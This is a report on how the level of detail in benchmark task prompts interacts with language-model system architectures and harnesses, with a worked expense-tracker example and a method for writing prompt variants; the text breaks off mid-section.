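# How specific, semi-vague and vague prompts affect benchmarks of language-model systems, and how to keep them from favouring one architecture

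## Benchmark prompts, levels of detail and system architectures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for scoring them, that researchers and companies use to compare computer systems. For systems built on a language model (a program that takes in text and produces text, and in many products also issues commands to other software), a task usually opens with a written request to repair some code, write a program or sort some files. Every system gets the same request, which is fair for many purposes. But the writer of the request decides how much detail to include, and a request that spells everything out rewards different abilities, and sometimes a different system design, than a one-line request does.

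### What a benchmark task contains

Coding and agent benchmarks package their tasks in much the same way. A typical example is Terminal-Bench, a widely used benchmark of command-line work. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each Terminal-Bench task has four components: an instruction in ordinary language, a container (an isolated computing environment) with the starting files and programs, a test suite that checks the result, and a reference solution that shows one valid approach. Some benchmarks also supply tools. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) give each task its own set, including distractor tools that lead to the wrong data and restricted tools that a careful system should not use.

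The grader, which produces the score, may be a script, a second language model working from a rubric, or a person. For code, it is usually a set of automatic tests that the system cannot see while it works. *Meta-Task* (2026), a method for generating terminal tasks, withholds the reference solution from the system and keeps the tests in a separate folder for the verification stage. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows systems a few public checks on file formats and simple examples, but gives them little weight. Most of the score comes from hidden cases with renamed fields, missing values and injected noise, so that a system cannot succeed by hard-coding the expected answers.

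Hiding the tests has a second effect, which matters more for the wording of requests, because a visible test also serves as a specification. A system that can open the test file can find the required file name there, even if the request omits it. When the tests are hidden, the instruction becomes, in the words of Li and colleagues, "the only specification the agent sees". This is true in an empty folder but a little too strong as a general rule, since starting files and tool descriptions can also contain requirements.

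The prompt is part of what a benchmark measures with, so a flaw in the prompt can look like a flaw in the system. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives an example from an audit of Terminal-Bench. If a task asks for a script without naming a filepath, but the tests look for it at one specific path, a working script saved elsewhere fails. Anthropic advises that the task description should make clear everything the grader checks, and that two domain experts should independently reach the same verdict on a solution. It also considers a task that no frontier model ever passes more likely to be broken than hard.

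The usual validation routine can miss this fault. *FACET* (2026), another task-generation method, runs the tests once on an untouched environment, which must score 0, and once after the reference solution, which must score 1. This shows that someone who knows the full specification can solve the task. But a reference solution written from that specification will put the script in the right folder even if the request never mentions the folder.

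A deliberately vague prompt breaks Anthropic's rule. The rule suits a benchmark that measures how well systems follow clear instructions. An evaluator who wants to test how systems handle the requests with little detail that people often type has to drop the rule and grade the systems differently.

### One task at three levels of detail

For example, to test systems on building a small expense tracker, the evaluator starts with a reference specification that fully describes the intended program. The evaluator then uses it to write the hidden tests and three versions of the request.

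| Prompt style | Request |
|---|---|
| Specific | Write `expenses.py`, a Python command-line program. `add AMOUNT CATEGORY` appends a row to `expenses.csv` in the current folder, creating the file if necessary (columns: date, category, amount; today's date as YYYY-MM-DD; no header row). `total YYYY-MM` prints that month's sum with two decimals. Round each amount half up to two decimals before saving it. If the amount is not a positive number, print `invalid amount` to standard error, exit with code 2 and leave the file unchanged. |
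| Semi-vague | Write an expense tracker that lets me add an expense with a category, saves everything to a file and shows monthly totals. |
| Vague | I need something to keep track of my spending. |

A specific prompt states everything the grader will check. A semi-vague prompt names the main features but leaves some checked details open, and a vague prompt gives only the general aim. Suppose a hidden test runs `add 4.125 food` and expects to find 4.13 in the file. Python's built-in rounding turns 4.125 into 4.12, because it rounds exact halves to the nearest even digit. That result is a mistake under the specific prompt, which states the rounding rule, but a defensible choice under a semi-vague prompt that leaves the rule open. Given the vague prompt, a system might build a spreadsheet or a web page and fail every test, even though the person asking might well prefer it.

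The definitions depend on what the grader checks, not on the prompt's length. The specific version above does not cover an impossible month such as 2026-13, but it still counts as specific as long as no test includes one. A long prompt can also leave a lot open. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, describe a prompt for a travel-advice application that sets the task, the tone and several rules of behaviour, but not whether to warn users about bad weather or visa requirements.

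This report uses "specific", "semi-vague" and "vague" as working labels, since the research literature has no settled set of three. Most papers contrast "fully specified" or "well-specified" tasks with "underspecified" ones. Those that use more levels divide them differently. In *More Than a Score*, Zi, Menon and Guha (2025) arrange programming prompts from minimal to maximal detail without fixing a middle category. The nearest three-level scheme, in *RepoMAS* (2026), sorts individual requirements rather than whole prompts into those stated in the request, those a reader can infer from it or from ordinary domain knowledge, and those that typically emerge only during the work.

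The scheme helps show what a vague prompt takes away. In the tracker, the column order is a stated requirement. Any competent reader would infer that the monthly total should equal the sum of that month's saved amounts. If the folder already held an old expense file separated by semicolons, the system would discover during the work that it had to handle that format. But once the prompt omits the exit code, a system can't infer the number 2 from a wish to track spending or discover it in an empty folder, so it could pass a test that still requires that code only by luck.

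### Missing, ambiguous and reworded information

From here on, underspecification means that a request leaves out information, such as the rounding rule, or states it ambiguously. For example, "last month's total" could mean the total for the previous calendar month or for the past thirty days. Rewording alone is not underspecification. A request that opens with "hey, could you make me an `expenses.py`" and then gives every rule from the specific version is more casual but has the same content.

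Huang and colleagues distinguish between missing and ambiguous information in their benchmark. Each task has one full version and six reduced ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are ambiguous or missing. In a file-counting task, for instance, the full request is for a precise line count, the ambiguous-goal version is for a suitable summary, and the missing-goal version identifies the input file but not what to produce.

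Other papers draw the lines elsewhere, and the vocabulary shifts with them. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, reserve "underspecification" for requests that lack critical information and call a request with several valid readings semantically ambiguous. Yang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, go the other way and count omitted detail as one type of ambiguity, which they call vagueness. They also give a formal test. Let I and I′ be two plausible interpretations of a request, and let F_I(x) be the output expected under interpretation I for an input x. The request is ambiguous for code generation only if

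∃ I, I′, x such that F_I(x) ≠ F_I′(x).

For the tracker, x is the amount 4.125, and the two outputs are 4.13 and 4.12. The test is practical because it requires only finding an input for which the grader could see the difference, not analysing the sentence's grammar.

This depends on what counts as "plausible", and one of the paper's own examples is doubtful. A request to return the product of the digits of a number is supposed to allow two readings, all the digits or only the odd ones, so that 3526 gives 180 or 15. Few people would think of the odd digits unprompted, so the deletion looks more like it has produced a clear request for a different program. Pu and colleagues check for this and discard such variants as new tasks. For example, cutting the age range from a request for all users aged 18 to 34 leaves a valid request for all users.

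Studies disagree on whether missing or ambiguous information does more harm. Huang and colleagues found that missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information did, for goals, context and constraints. Pu and colleagues observed that vague wording can be particularly hard, because a phrase like "the file" often leads a system to make a wrong assumption confidently, whereas missing information might have prompted it to ask. Part of the disagreement comes from the set-up of *AM-Bench*, where nobody answers questions, so a system that stops to ask about a missing goal does not finish the task. When Huang and colleagues estimated what would happen if such questions led to full information, ambiguous goals lowered success more than missing ones.

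Models also sometimes meet requirements that the prompt doesn't state. Yang, Shi and colleagues tested 60 requirements across three kinds of application and found that, in 41.1% of cases, models satisfied a requirement at least 98% of the time without seeing it in the prompt. The figure was 70.7% for format requirements and 22.9% for conditional ones, which apply only in particular circumstances. By that pattern, a system given a loose request for a tracker would probably print a tidy total, but would be less likely to handle a negative amount as intended. The models tested (GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3) are old by now and the rates have surely changed, so the gap between routine and conditional requirements is more useful than the exact figures.

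Some of the large score changes attributed to rewording prompts have other causes. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten wordings of minimal prompts with ten wordings of prompts that stated the task and the permitted answers. On multiple-choice questions, the spread in performance across wordings averaged 20–30% for the minimal prompts and only 2–3% for the full ones. Much of the apparent sensitivity to phrasing therefore came from missing instructions. However, the models were small, the tasks were classification rather than programming, and the full prompts did worse on one news dataset. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) attributes much of the remaining sensitivity to overly rigid graders that mark a correct reply wrong for using a synonym.

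For coding, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) separate a request's content from its phrasing most cleanly in *RealSWE*. They vary the two independently while keeping the underlying task and the reference fix the same, and find that phrasing alone has only small effects, which differ between models. They criticise earlier work for changing both at once. The tracker prompts have the same fault, because the vague one is both chattier and less detailed than the specific one. "Develop a system for recording personal expenditure" is just as vague as the chatty prompt but formal, and an evaluator who writes several versions of a task has to vary content and phrasing separately.

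### Three architectures

A system's architecture is the arrangement of its model calls, roles, tools and control steps. Three architectures are enough for most comparisons.

The simplest architecture is one model call. The model writes a program from the request, and the grader is the first to run it. If the model used Python's built-in rounding in the tracker, the result of 4.12 reaches the tests unchecked.

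An agent with tools runs the same model in a loop. The model proposes an action, the surrounding software carries it out and the output goes back to the model, until the model marks the task complete. Terminus 2, the reference agent released with Terminal-Bench, has the model return an analysis, a plan, a list of commands and a completion flag at each step. Such an agent can look in the folder, run `add 4.125 food` and read the file, but it can correct the code only if it has information about what the file should contain.

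A team of agents splits the work among several roles, often with a planner in charge. Donato, Hagar-Dent and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Role-Based Multi-Agent Code Generation on Repository-Scale Problems*, built one for Java projects. A planning agent reads a requirements document, breaks it into an ordered list of tasks, defines agents with suitable roles and assigns the tasks to them. Each coding agent passes a summary of its work to the next. In one variant, an assessing agent then compares the code with the requirements and sends the planner a list of problems, for up to ten rounds. Other agent teams have fixed roles, such as requirements analyst, architect, developer and tester. Given the vague tracker prompt, a requirements analyst would turn the one-line request into a list of features and rules before any agent wrote code.

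The boundaries between system architectures are not sharp. A fixed chain of calls, each feeding its result into the next prompt, falls between a single call and an agent. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) counts an agent whose tools include other agents as a team. Recording which calls ran, in what order and with what tools is more useful to an evaluator than relying on the architecture's label.

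Adding agents does not guarantee a better result. In Donato and colleagues' study, the team with the assessing agent covered 78% of the behaviours found in the original projects, against 61% for a single model asked to write the code directly. Both used the same model and requirements document. Language models judged coverage by comparing the code with requirements, so these figures measure whether features appear to be present, not whether they work. Only 40% of the team's classes compiled, against 31% of the single model's, and the team cost about three to four times as much on most groups of projects. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compared a single agent with a planner and executor that shared its model and tools. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the pair succeeded on 78.8% of tasks and the single agent on 74.8%, but the single agent did slightly better on one of the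 business platforms.

### Model and harness

The same model can sit inside all three architectures. What changes is the harness, the software around the model that assembles its context, runs its tools and controls its loop. The model interprets the text it receives and proposes what to do; the harness decides which text that is and what happens to the proposal. A test of "an agent" is therefore always a test of the two together, as Anthropic points out. (Anthropic also speaks of an "evaluation harness", the software that runs the benchmark and collects the scores, which is a different thing.)

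The harness complicates any study of prompt styles, because the model rarely receives the benchmark's request alone. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, separate the benchmark's own instructions, such as a required output format, from the material a harness adds, such as worked examples, planning routines and rules for retrying after an error. If a harness adds an instruction to write out requirements before coding, its model gets help with a request like "I need something to keep track of my spending" that a model called without a harness does not get.

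The meaning of a score also depends on which parts of the system the evaluator held fixed. Zhu and colleagues imagine two models that score 62 and 58 on the same benchmark. If both ran in the same harness, the difference reflects how the models perform in that harness. If each ran in an agent tuned for it, the scores compare two complete systems, and the four-point difference could come from the models or the agents. To isolate the effect of the architecture, the evaluator has to run the same model in every architecture.

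Even then the answer may hold only for that model. Huang and colleagues ran five models in each of four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in all, and found that the same change of harness could raise one model's success rate and lower another's.

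## How a prompt's level of detail can favour one architecture

Cutting detail from a request usually lowers every system's score. It favours one architecture only if it lowers some systems' scores more than others. To detect this, an evaluator has to run at least two systems on at least two versions of the same tasks. Huang and colleagues compared harnesses this way in *AM-Bench*, but most studies vary only the system or only the instructions. The case for most of the mechanisms below therefore rests partly on measurement and partly on inference.

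### When the prompt already contains the plan

Suppose a planner receives the specific tracker prompt and has to write instructions for a coding agent. The instructions must name the file, define the two commands, list the columns, give the rounding rule and say what happens to an invalid amount, all of which the prompt already specifies. The best the planner can do is copy these details, which uses extra tokens, and it may introduce a mistake. For example, if it shortens "round half up" to "round", the coding agent may use Python's built-in rounding and fail the 4.125 test.

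*Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) studies teams of tool-using agents in which a planner is instructed to write a "decision-complete" plan, meaning one that leaves the executing agent no judgement calls. A specific prompt is already close to being such a plan.

The closest measurement comes from Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development*. They gave agents a detailed requirements document for each of 50 Python projects and had them build the software from scratch. They compared three arrangements using the same tools: one agent doing everything, a developer followed by a tester, and a designer followed by a developer and a tester. A language model then marked each requirement in the document as implemented or not, so the agents could see in advance what the grader would check. Averaged over two Gemini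 2.5 models, the single agent met 45.7% of requirements, the developer and tester met 49.5%, and the team with a designer met 27.7%.

Zeng and colleagues suspect, but did not test separately, that the developer treated the design as authoritative and paid less attention to the requirements document, although it still had a copy, and so reproduced the designer's errors in the code. The team with the designer was the cheapest of the three, at $5.36 per project against $6.58 and $6.64. Because every agent received the full document, the study cannot show whether the designer would have helped with a vague request. It may have been a poor designer regardless of how detailed the prompt was.

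Planning also has uses that a detailed prompt does not replace. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same harness with and without a task list that the model writes at the start and updates as it works. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked GitHub issues, the list raised the success rate of the smallest model, Nemotron-3 30B, from 13.6% to 25.2%. The share of that model's runs that ended before it had edited a file fell from 68.6% to 27.8%. For the two strongest models, success fell by two percentage points or less and the cost per task dropped by about 30%, mostly because they did less checking after their edits. In *DCAS* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter coding model improved from 42.8% to 48.2% when it wrote a plan before starting, and to 57.8% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the plan.

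In Fan and colleagues' experiment, the list mainly kept a weak model from giving up. The specific tracker prompt makes clear what the user wants, but it doesn't keep a model from giving up. So the claim that a planner adds little to a specific prompt is most plausible for capable models and for planning roles that mainly interpret the request. A planner may still help a weak model a lot, even when the prompt is a complete specification.

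A prompt can also take over the sequencing by listing the steps. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) criticise some earlier benchmarks for this in *The Tool Decathlon*, because step-by-step instructions reduce the agent's role in planning. Such a list can also keep an agent from finishing the task. *Harnesses for Inference-Time Alignment over Execution Trajectories* (2026) describes a Terminal-Bench scheduling task on which an agent succeeded with three opening steps (read the inputs, identify feasible sizes, select shared shapes) and its own judgement after that. Given a much fuller procedure, the agent kept revising intermediate decisions and never finished. This is one case, and the procedure came from the harness. The same text in a benchmark prompt would presumably hurt an agent that works by trial and error more than it would hurt a fixed chain of calls, which follows a set order anyway.

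### When the prompt leaves the plan open

With the vague tracker prompt, which architecture has the advantage depends on where a system can find the missing details. If the folder holds the old semicolon-separated expense file, an agent with tools can open it and continue in the same format, while a single model call has no access to it. The specific prompt would have given both systems the format, so leaving the format out widens the agent's lead.

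Toolathlon, the benchmark that *The Tool Decathlon* introduces, relies on this kind of recoverable detail. One task asks the agent to update candidate information in a company's HR records from a set of résumés. The request does not give the format for the entries or say where to find out which jobs are still open, but the database contains earlier entries to imitate and the job listings are in the same workspace, so a careful agent can reach the one correct result without guessing. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) follows a similar rule when it turns recorded tool use into tasks. The model writing the request must remove tool names but keep paths, file names, web addresses and identifiers. *MCP-Bench* (2025) removes tool names and steps from its fuzzy versions, and adds more than 100 irrelevant tools to each task.

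These rules are evidence of what the benchmark builders wanted to test, but they don't measure how much more a single call's performance drops than an agent's when the prompt omits details. If the missing details are in a file that only one system can open, that system almost certainly has an advantage, but the size of the advantage is unknown.

Other details are not in the folder. A requirements analyst can expand the vague request into categories, monthly totals and a rule for refunds, but the hidden tests still require `expenses.py` with an `add` command. The team fails them just as the single call does, after using more resources. A grader that accepts only one reading can even reverse the advantage, because a system that writes the most conventional short script is more likely to match the reference by accident than one that tries to work out what the user might need. This seems likely,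 but the studies here do not isolate the effect.

Asking the user for missing details doesn't work on benchmarks such as *AM-Bench*, where nobody answers, so developers adapt their systems. For example, the planner prompt in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* forbids plans that depend on the user supplying something, and the paper explains that this wording should stop the executor from falling back on clarification. That makes sense on a benchmark without a user, but with a real user the same harness would still guess details such as which currency to use, even when the user could easily tell it.

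An open request does not guarantee that an agent will explore, either. Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, had Claude Code choose 10,000 training examples for a vision-language model from a pool of 665,000, with ten attempts per session. They varied how much the instructions prescribed:

| Instructions | Attempts that tried a new kind of method | Mean score of the trained model | Best score |
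|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 27% | 33.7 | 34.0 |
| Optional list of strategies | 43% | 33.8 | 34.0 |
| Must justify each change with evidence | 34% | 32.9 | 33.3 |
| Must adapt a published method each time | 67% | 34.0 | 34.9 |

Without guidance, the agent mostly adjusted the proportions of different data sources. The optional list led it to try a wider range of approaches but did not improve its results. One of the two binding rules helped and the other hurt. The evidence for these effects on scores is weaker than the evidence for the change in behaviour, because each condition had only about three sessions and the scores differed by around a point.

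The experiment used one agent for these comparisons, so it did not compare architectures. But the rule about adapting published methods could be placed in either the benchmark's prompt or one competing system's harness. A system with the rule in its harness has an advantage under the open-ended prompt, and loses it once the rule is in the prompt that every system receives. Kang and colleagues conclude that open-ended instructions and prescriptive protocols are suited to different scientific questions.

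### When the prompt fits one system's habits

A detailed prompt can also favour a system by calling for what that system produces by default. The specific tracker prompt calls for one Python file and a CSV, which is what a single model call tends to produce. A team with an architect may have a template with separate folders for source code, tests and documentation, and would have to depart from it. If the prompt had required a storage module, a reporting module and a test suite, the template would have helped the team. Both prompts are fully specific, so an evaluator who matched them only for level of detail would not notice that they favour different systems.

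The measurements closest to this mechanism concern tool names rather than task wording. Fan and colleagues replaced their harness's named tools, such as one for reading files and one for editing them, with a plain command line. Nemotron-3 30B's score on SWE-Bench Verified fell from 25.2% to 10.2%. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its command-line runs ended after it called tools that no longer existed, apparently because it had learned those calls in training. The largest Nemotron model did slightly better with the command line alone. Without the named tools, Mistral Medium 3.5 scored 23.2 points lower on SWE-Bench Verified but 6.7 points higher on Terminal-Bench, where it already did most of its work through the command line.

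A model's habits can therefore add more than 20 points to its score when the interface suits them. It is not known whether naming a file layout or algorithm in a task prompt has as large an effect. Such details could plausibly favour one architecture, but the effect may be smaller because a model can adapt to a requested folder layout more easily than to a missing tool.

### The harness and the parser as hidden variables

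In their paper on evaluation targets, Zhu and colleagues illustrate the difference between a benchmark's own instructions and what a harness adds. The function-calling benchmark BFCL mainly contains task instructions, which specify how the model should format its calls. The agent library smolagents adds control instructions, in the form of worked examples and routines for planning and replanning. For the tracker, "exit with code 2" is a task instruction and "list the requirements before you write code" is a control instruction.

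The sentence "Reply with the program in a single code block" is there for the parser, the component that finds the answer or the tool call in the model's reply. The user does not care about it, but it looks like part of the task. Zhu and colleagues point out that one parser may accept an attempted call that another rejects, and one harness may allow a retry where another counts a failure. An evaluator who writes a vague version by cutting everything but the first line will also cut the code-block sentence. A team of agents whose final message contains design notes and three code blocks may then fail because the parser took the wrong block, and the result will look like poor handling of vague requests.

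Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UniACE*, measured how much such choices can move scores. The team, which overlaps with that of the evaluation-targets paper, argues that a score depends on the environment as well as on the model and harness. To make all three explicit, they split each of seven benchmarks into instructions, tools and an environment, kept its original rule for success, and ran models through one shared harness. They then compared the results with the scores reported under each benchmark's own harness:

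| Benchmark and task type | Model | Own harness | Shared harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBench, databases | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| AgentBench, databases | Llama-2-70B | 13.0% | 55.5% |
| τ-bench, retail customer service | GPT-4o | 61.2% | 28.7% |
| τ-bench, retail customer service | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.0% | 55.7% |
| MultiAgentBench, bargaining | Llama-3.1-70B | 72.1% | 38.4% |

On the database tasks, the execution records suggest that GPT-3.5-Turbo gained largely because the original harness had failed to parse its text commands, while the shared harness used structured tool calls. On the retail tasks, the ranking of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o reversed. GPT-4o is the stronger model by most other measures, so the reversal was probably due more to the shared harness than to the models' abilities. The paper's own inspection supports this explanation, since it found that GPT-4o's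 longer replies sometimes delayed a tool call or broke its format.

Parsing also affected safety scores, since a system can look cautious when its unsafe commands fail to parse. On Agent-SafetyBench, Llama-3.1-70B's share of safe interactions fell from 31.2% to 21.0% under the shared harness, and the researchers suggest this was because more of its actions were executed.

The test environment affects the scores of systems that explore. On BFCL's web-search tasks, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 24.5% with live web access and 59.0% with saved copies of the relevant pages. Some live pages had disappeared or blocked automated access. The saved copies also changed what the model could find and how cleanly the content was presented, so the gap reflects more than the web's unreliability.

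These effects are large, but the comparison changed prompts, memory, tool formats and retry rules together, and many of the models are old. Zhu and colleagues claim only that a shared harness is explicit, not that it is neutral. Their results show that a harness can favour one model over another. They did not vary the detail of the tasks, so we can't tell from their results whether a harness does this more under vague prompts than specific ones.

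Newer coding models seem less sensitive to the choice of harness. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a benchmark of repository tasks, differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the choice of model 2.7% and the choice of harness 0.3%. For GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, only one of six comparisons between harnesses showed a significant difference, of 1.7 points. The harness had more effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) also reports a smaller spread across harnesses for newer models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 33.6% to 53.6%, and Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 from 73.2% to 77.6%. The second range combines two models, so the harness may explain only part of it.

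When strong models work on clear repository tasks, the choice of harness probably won't decide the ranking. But a small average difference between harnesses can hide large differences at each level of prompt detail, because one system may be ahead on specific prompts and the other on vague ones. Averages can also hide small faults. In the same benchmark, two harnesses put a different version of the Node runtime in the agent's path from the one the grader used, and 13 runs failed after the agent rebuilt a component for the wrong version.

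### Calculating the interaction

The interaction effect expresses how far a change of prompt style shifts the gap between two systems. For systems A and B:

Interaction = [score of A on specific − score of B on specific] − [score of A on vague − score of B on vague]

Let A be a single agent with tools and B a team with a requirements analyst. All the scores in this table are invented.

| Invented case | A, specific | B, specific | A, vague | B, vague | Interaction |
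|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lead changes hands | 80 | 76 | 40 | 52 | 4 − (−12) = 16 |
| Both lose the same amount | 80 | 76 | 50 | 46 | 4 − 4 = 0 |
| Almost nobody passes the vague version | 80 | 60 | 1 | 0 | 20 − 1 = 19 |

In the top row, A leads by 4 points on specific prompts and trails by 12 on vague ones, so the extra detail raises A's score by 16 points more than B's. The difference is the same if calculated from each system's drop between specific and vague prompts, which is 40 points for A and 24 for B. A negative result would mean that specific prompts favour B.

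In the middle row, the vague prompt lowers both systems' scores by the same large amount, so there is no interaction between prompt and system. A headline such as "scores fall 30 points on vague prompts" is therefore not evidence that vague prompts favour one architecture.

The bottom row has the largest interaction because the hidden tests require a file name that the prompt doesn't state. This pushes both scores to near zero, which leaves no room for A's 20-point lead. The formula cannot distinguish this from a real strength of B's, so an evaluator has to look at the four scores as well as the result. Likewise, a prompt detailed enough for every system to score 99% will hide any difference between them.

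With a semi-vague version, the evaluator can apply the formula twice, from specific to semi-vague and from semi-vague to vague. The two results may differ. For example, removing details such as the rounding rule could hurt both systems equally, and the analyst's advantage could appear only when the list of features is removed.

### When the difference is bias

An interaction between prompt style and architecture shows that prompt style affects the comparison. This is bias only if it makes the comparison wrong. If most people who want an expense tracker type a one-line prompt, a system that handles one-line prompts well is better for them and should score higher.

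Educational testing has long had a version of this problem, known as differential item functioning. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), a paper on translated language-model benchmarks, describes the idea. Differential item functioning occurs when a question is harder for one group than for another of equal ability, because something in the question unrelated to the skill being tested affects one group. If a group does worse because it has less of the skill, the question is working as intended.

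Whether the team's 12-point lead on the vague tracker prompt is a problem therefore depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. The vague prompt also tests how well systems guess what people want. That is a second, unwanted skill in a benchmark of how accurately systems implement a complete specification, but it belongs in a benchmark of how well they serve people who write one line, because guessing is a large part of that task.

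The parallel is weak where it relies on "equal ability". An exam board can estimate a candidate's ability from the other questions, but there is no independent measure of an architecture's ability at "software tasks in general", because any tasks used to estimate it will also be phrased in some style. *Position* (2025), which argues for tests designed for AI, warns that a benchmark may not measure the same thing even in two language models if their developers fine-tuned them on different data. A single call and a team of agents differ much more than two such models do.

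The evaluator therefore needs an outside reference, most naturally a stated mix of specific and vague requests. With the invented scores in the top row of the table, a benchmark of only specific prompts puts A ahead by 4 points. That result is unbiased for a company whose staff write complete specifications. But for a service where half the requests are vague, the team should lead by 4 points, so the benchmark ranks the wrong system first. Architecture bias is the difference between the benchmark's result and the result expected for the stated mix, so it depends on what the benchmark is used for.

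Evaluators could still defend a favourite system by choosing a convenient mix of requests. Zhu and colleagues partly address this by requiring evaluators to declare what they are comparing, and under which conditions, before they combine any scores. Their distinction between comparing models and comparing complete systems also applies here. A requirements analyst is a legitimate part of a complete product, but giving its help to only one of two models confounds the comparison between them, whatever the mix of requests.

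A benchmark needs a suitable grader as well as the right mix of prompts. Suppose real requests are vague and the benchmark uses vague prompts, but its tests accept only a program called `expenses.py`. The winning system has guessed the test author's habits, and it would lose its lead if the judges were users who are happy with a spreadsheet. A lead is deserved only if the grader accepts roughly what the people making the requests would accept.

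The mix of prompts may also depend on the system, which is a harder problem. People who find that an agent works better with a file name and an example will start to supply them, while users of a team that asks good questions may give less and less detail. No single mix is then fair to both systems. To find out which product serves people better, an evaluator would have to give each system the requests its own users learn to write.

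## Writing specific, semi-vague and vague versions of one task

To compare systems across prompt styles, an evaluator needs versions of a task that differ only in how much information they give the system. Most of the work is making sure that nothing else differs. A reliable order is to write the reference specification, split it into separate requirements, mark which ones the grader checks, remove some requirements or make them vaguer, confirm that nothing else changed, and run the versions on real systems.

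### Writing the reference specification

A reference specification should define the required result and leave the method open. Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) had to rewrite several prompts to achieve this in *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, which tested coding agents on seven stages of the analysis of fruit-fly experiments, from tracking the flies in video to the final statistics. In one stage, the agent labels each leg as swinging or on the ground. The first prompt for this stage contained a specialist's algorithm based on thresholds for each leg, and agents kept to similar methods. After the researchers removed the algorithm, the solutions became more varied and some agents trained a model instead.

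Other prompts left too much open. Velocity is calculated from the difference between successive video frames, so a recording of n frames gives n − 1 values. The velocity prompt did not specify the output length, and agents padded the output in different ways. The prompt for the statistics stage did not define a sample for the Mann-Whitney U test, which compares two groups, so agents pooled the data differently, sometimes in equally valid ways. The researchers added both details to the prompts.

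For the tracker, "write the file with Python's csv module" would dictate a method, whereas the column order is part of the result.

Some disagreements between a prompt and a grader can be fixed by changing the grader or the reference solution instead of lengthening the prompt. One of the fly prompts required the agent to list its output in a particular order only to simplify grading. Horstmann and colleagues dropped the rule and had the grader match up the items. In the statistics stage, the reference solution left out some of the data, but the prompt didn't include this instruction, so they changed the reference solution. In their checks, they also found errors in the scientists' feature definitions that had survived several rounds of peer review. They recommend that several people, including specialists, check both the prompt and the reference solution.

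### Splitting the specification and marking what the grader checks

The evaluator then splits the specification into requirements small enough to remove one at a time, much as *RepoMAS* does with its "atomic, independently verifiable requirements". It helps to label each requirement by the kind of information it contains. LHAW (Long-Horizon Augmented Workflows), the method that Pu and colleagues developed for turning complete tasks into underspecified ones, has four kinds:

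- The goal is what to produce and what counts as finished.
- Constraints are the rules, limits and methods to follow.
- Inputs are the files, data sources and systems to use.
- Context is the background knowledge needed to understand the request, such as jargon or business rules.

The table applies this to the tracker. The specific prompt states all 15 requirements, so only the other two versions have columns.

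| Requirement | Kind | Checked by tests | Semi-vague | Vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record expenses | Goal | Yes | Stated | Stated |
| Give each expense a category | Goal | Yes | Stated | Absent |
| Save the records to a file | Goal | Yes | Stated | Absent |
| Show monthly totals | Goal | Yes | Stated | Absent |
| Name the program `expenses.py` | Goal | Yes | Absent | Absent |
| Use the commands `add AMOUNT CATEGORY` and `total YYYY-MM` | Goal | Yes | Absent | Absent |
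| Name the data file `expenses.csv` | Goal | Yes | Blurred ("a file") | Absent |
| Order the columns as date, category, amount | Goal | Yes | Absent | Absent |
| Leave out a header row | Goal | Yes | Absent | Absent |
| Write dates as YYYY-MM-DD | Context | Yes | Absent | Absent |
| Round amounts half up before saving | Constraint | Yes | Absent | Absent |
| Print totals with two decimals | Constraint | Yes | Absent | Absent |
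| Exit with code 2 after an invalid amount | Constraint | Yes | Absent | Absent |
| Leave the file unchanged after an invalid amount | Constraint | Yes | Absent | Absent |
| Print `invalid amount` to standard error | Constraint | No | Absent | Absent |

The semi-vague version states 4 of the 14 checked requirements and mentions a fifth imprecisely, and the vague version states 1. The labels are less exact than the counts, because the date row could be labelled either goal or context. LHAW treats an output format as part of the goal but a convention such as standard date formats as context.

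In this example, the tests check the exit code but not the error message. An evaluator who removed only the error message from the prompt would get the same scores and might conclude that the systems cope well with missing detail.

Published benchmarks often have the opposite fault, in which the tests check a requirement that even the full prompt leaves out. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a language-model agent compared each of 731 instructions with its tests and reference solution, and a person reviewed what it flagged. The audit flagged 161 tasks. In some, the tests checked things that the instruction never mentioned. In others, the instruction gave away details of the solution, often in long requirements sections copied from the reference code. After this audit and a second one of failed runs, the benchmark kept 642 tasks, some of them repaired. An evaluator who skips such an audit may start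 from a "specific" prompt that is already semi-vague, and will then underestimate how much detail matters.

### Choosing what to remove

In LHAW, a language model first finds the pieces of a prompt that could be removed and gives each one two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality measures how badly the task goes wrong if the system uses the wrong value. Guessability measures how easily the system can recover the right one. Together they give a priority for removal:

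priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

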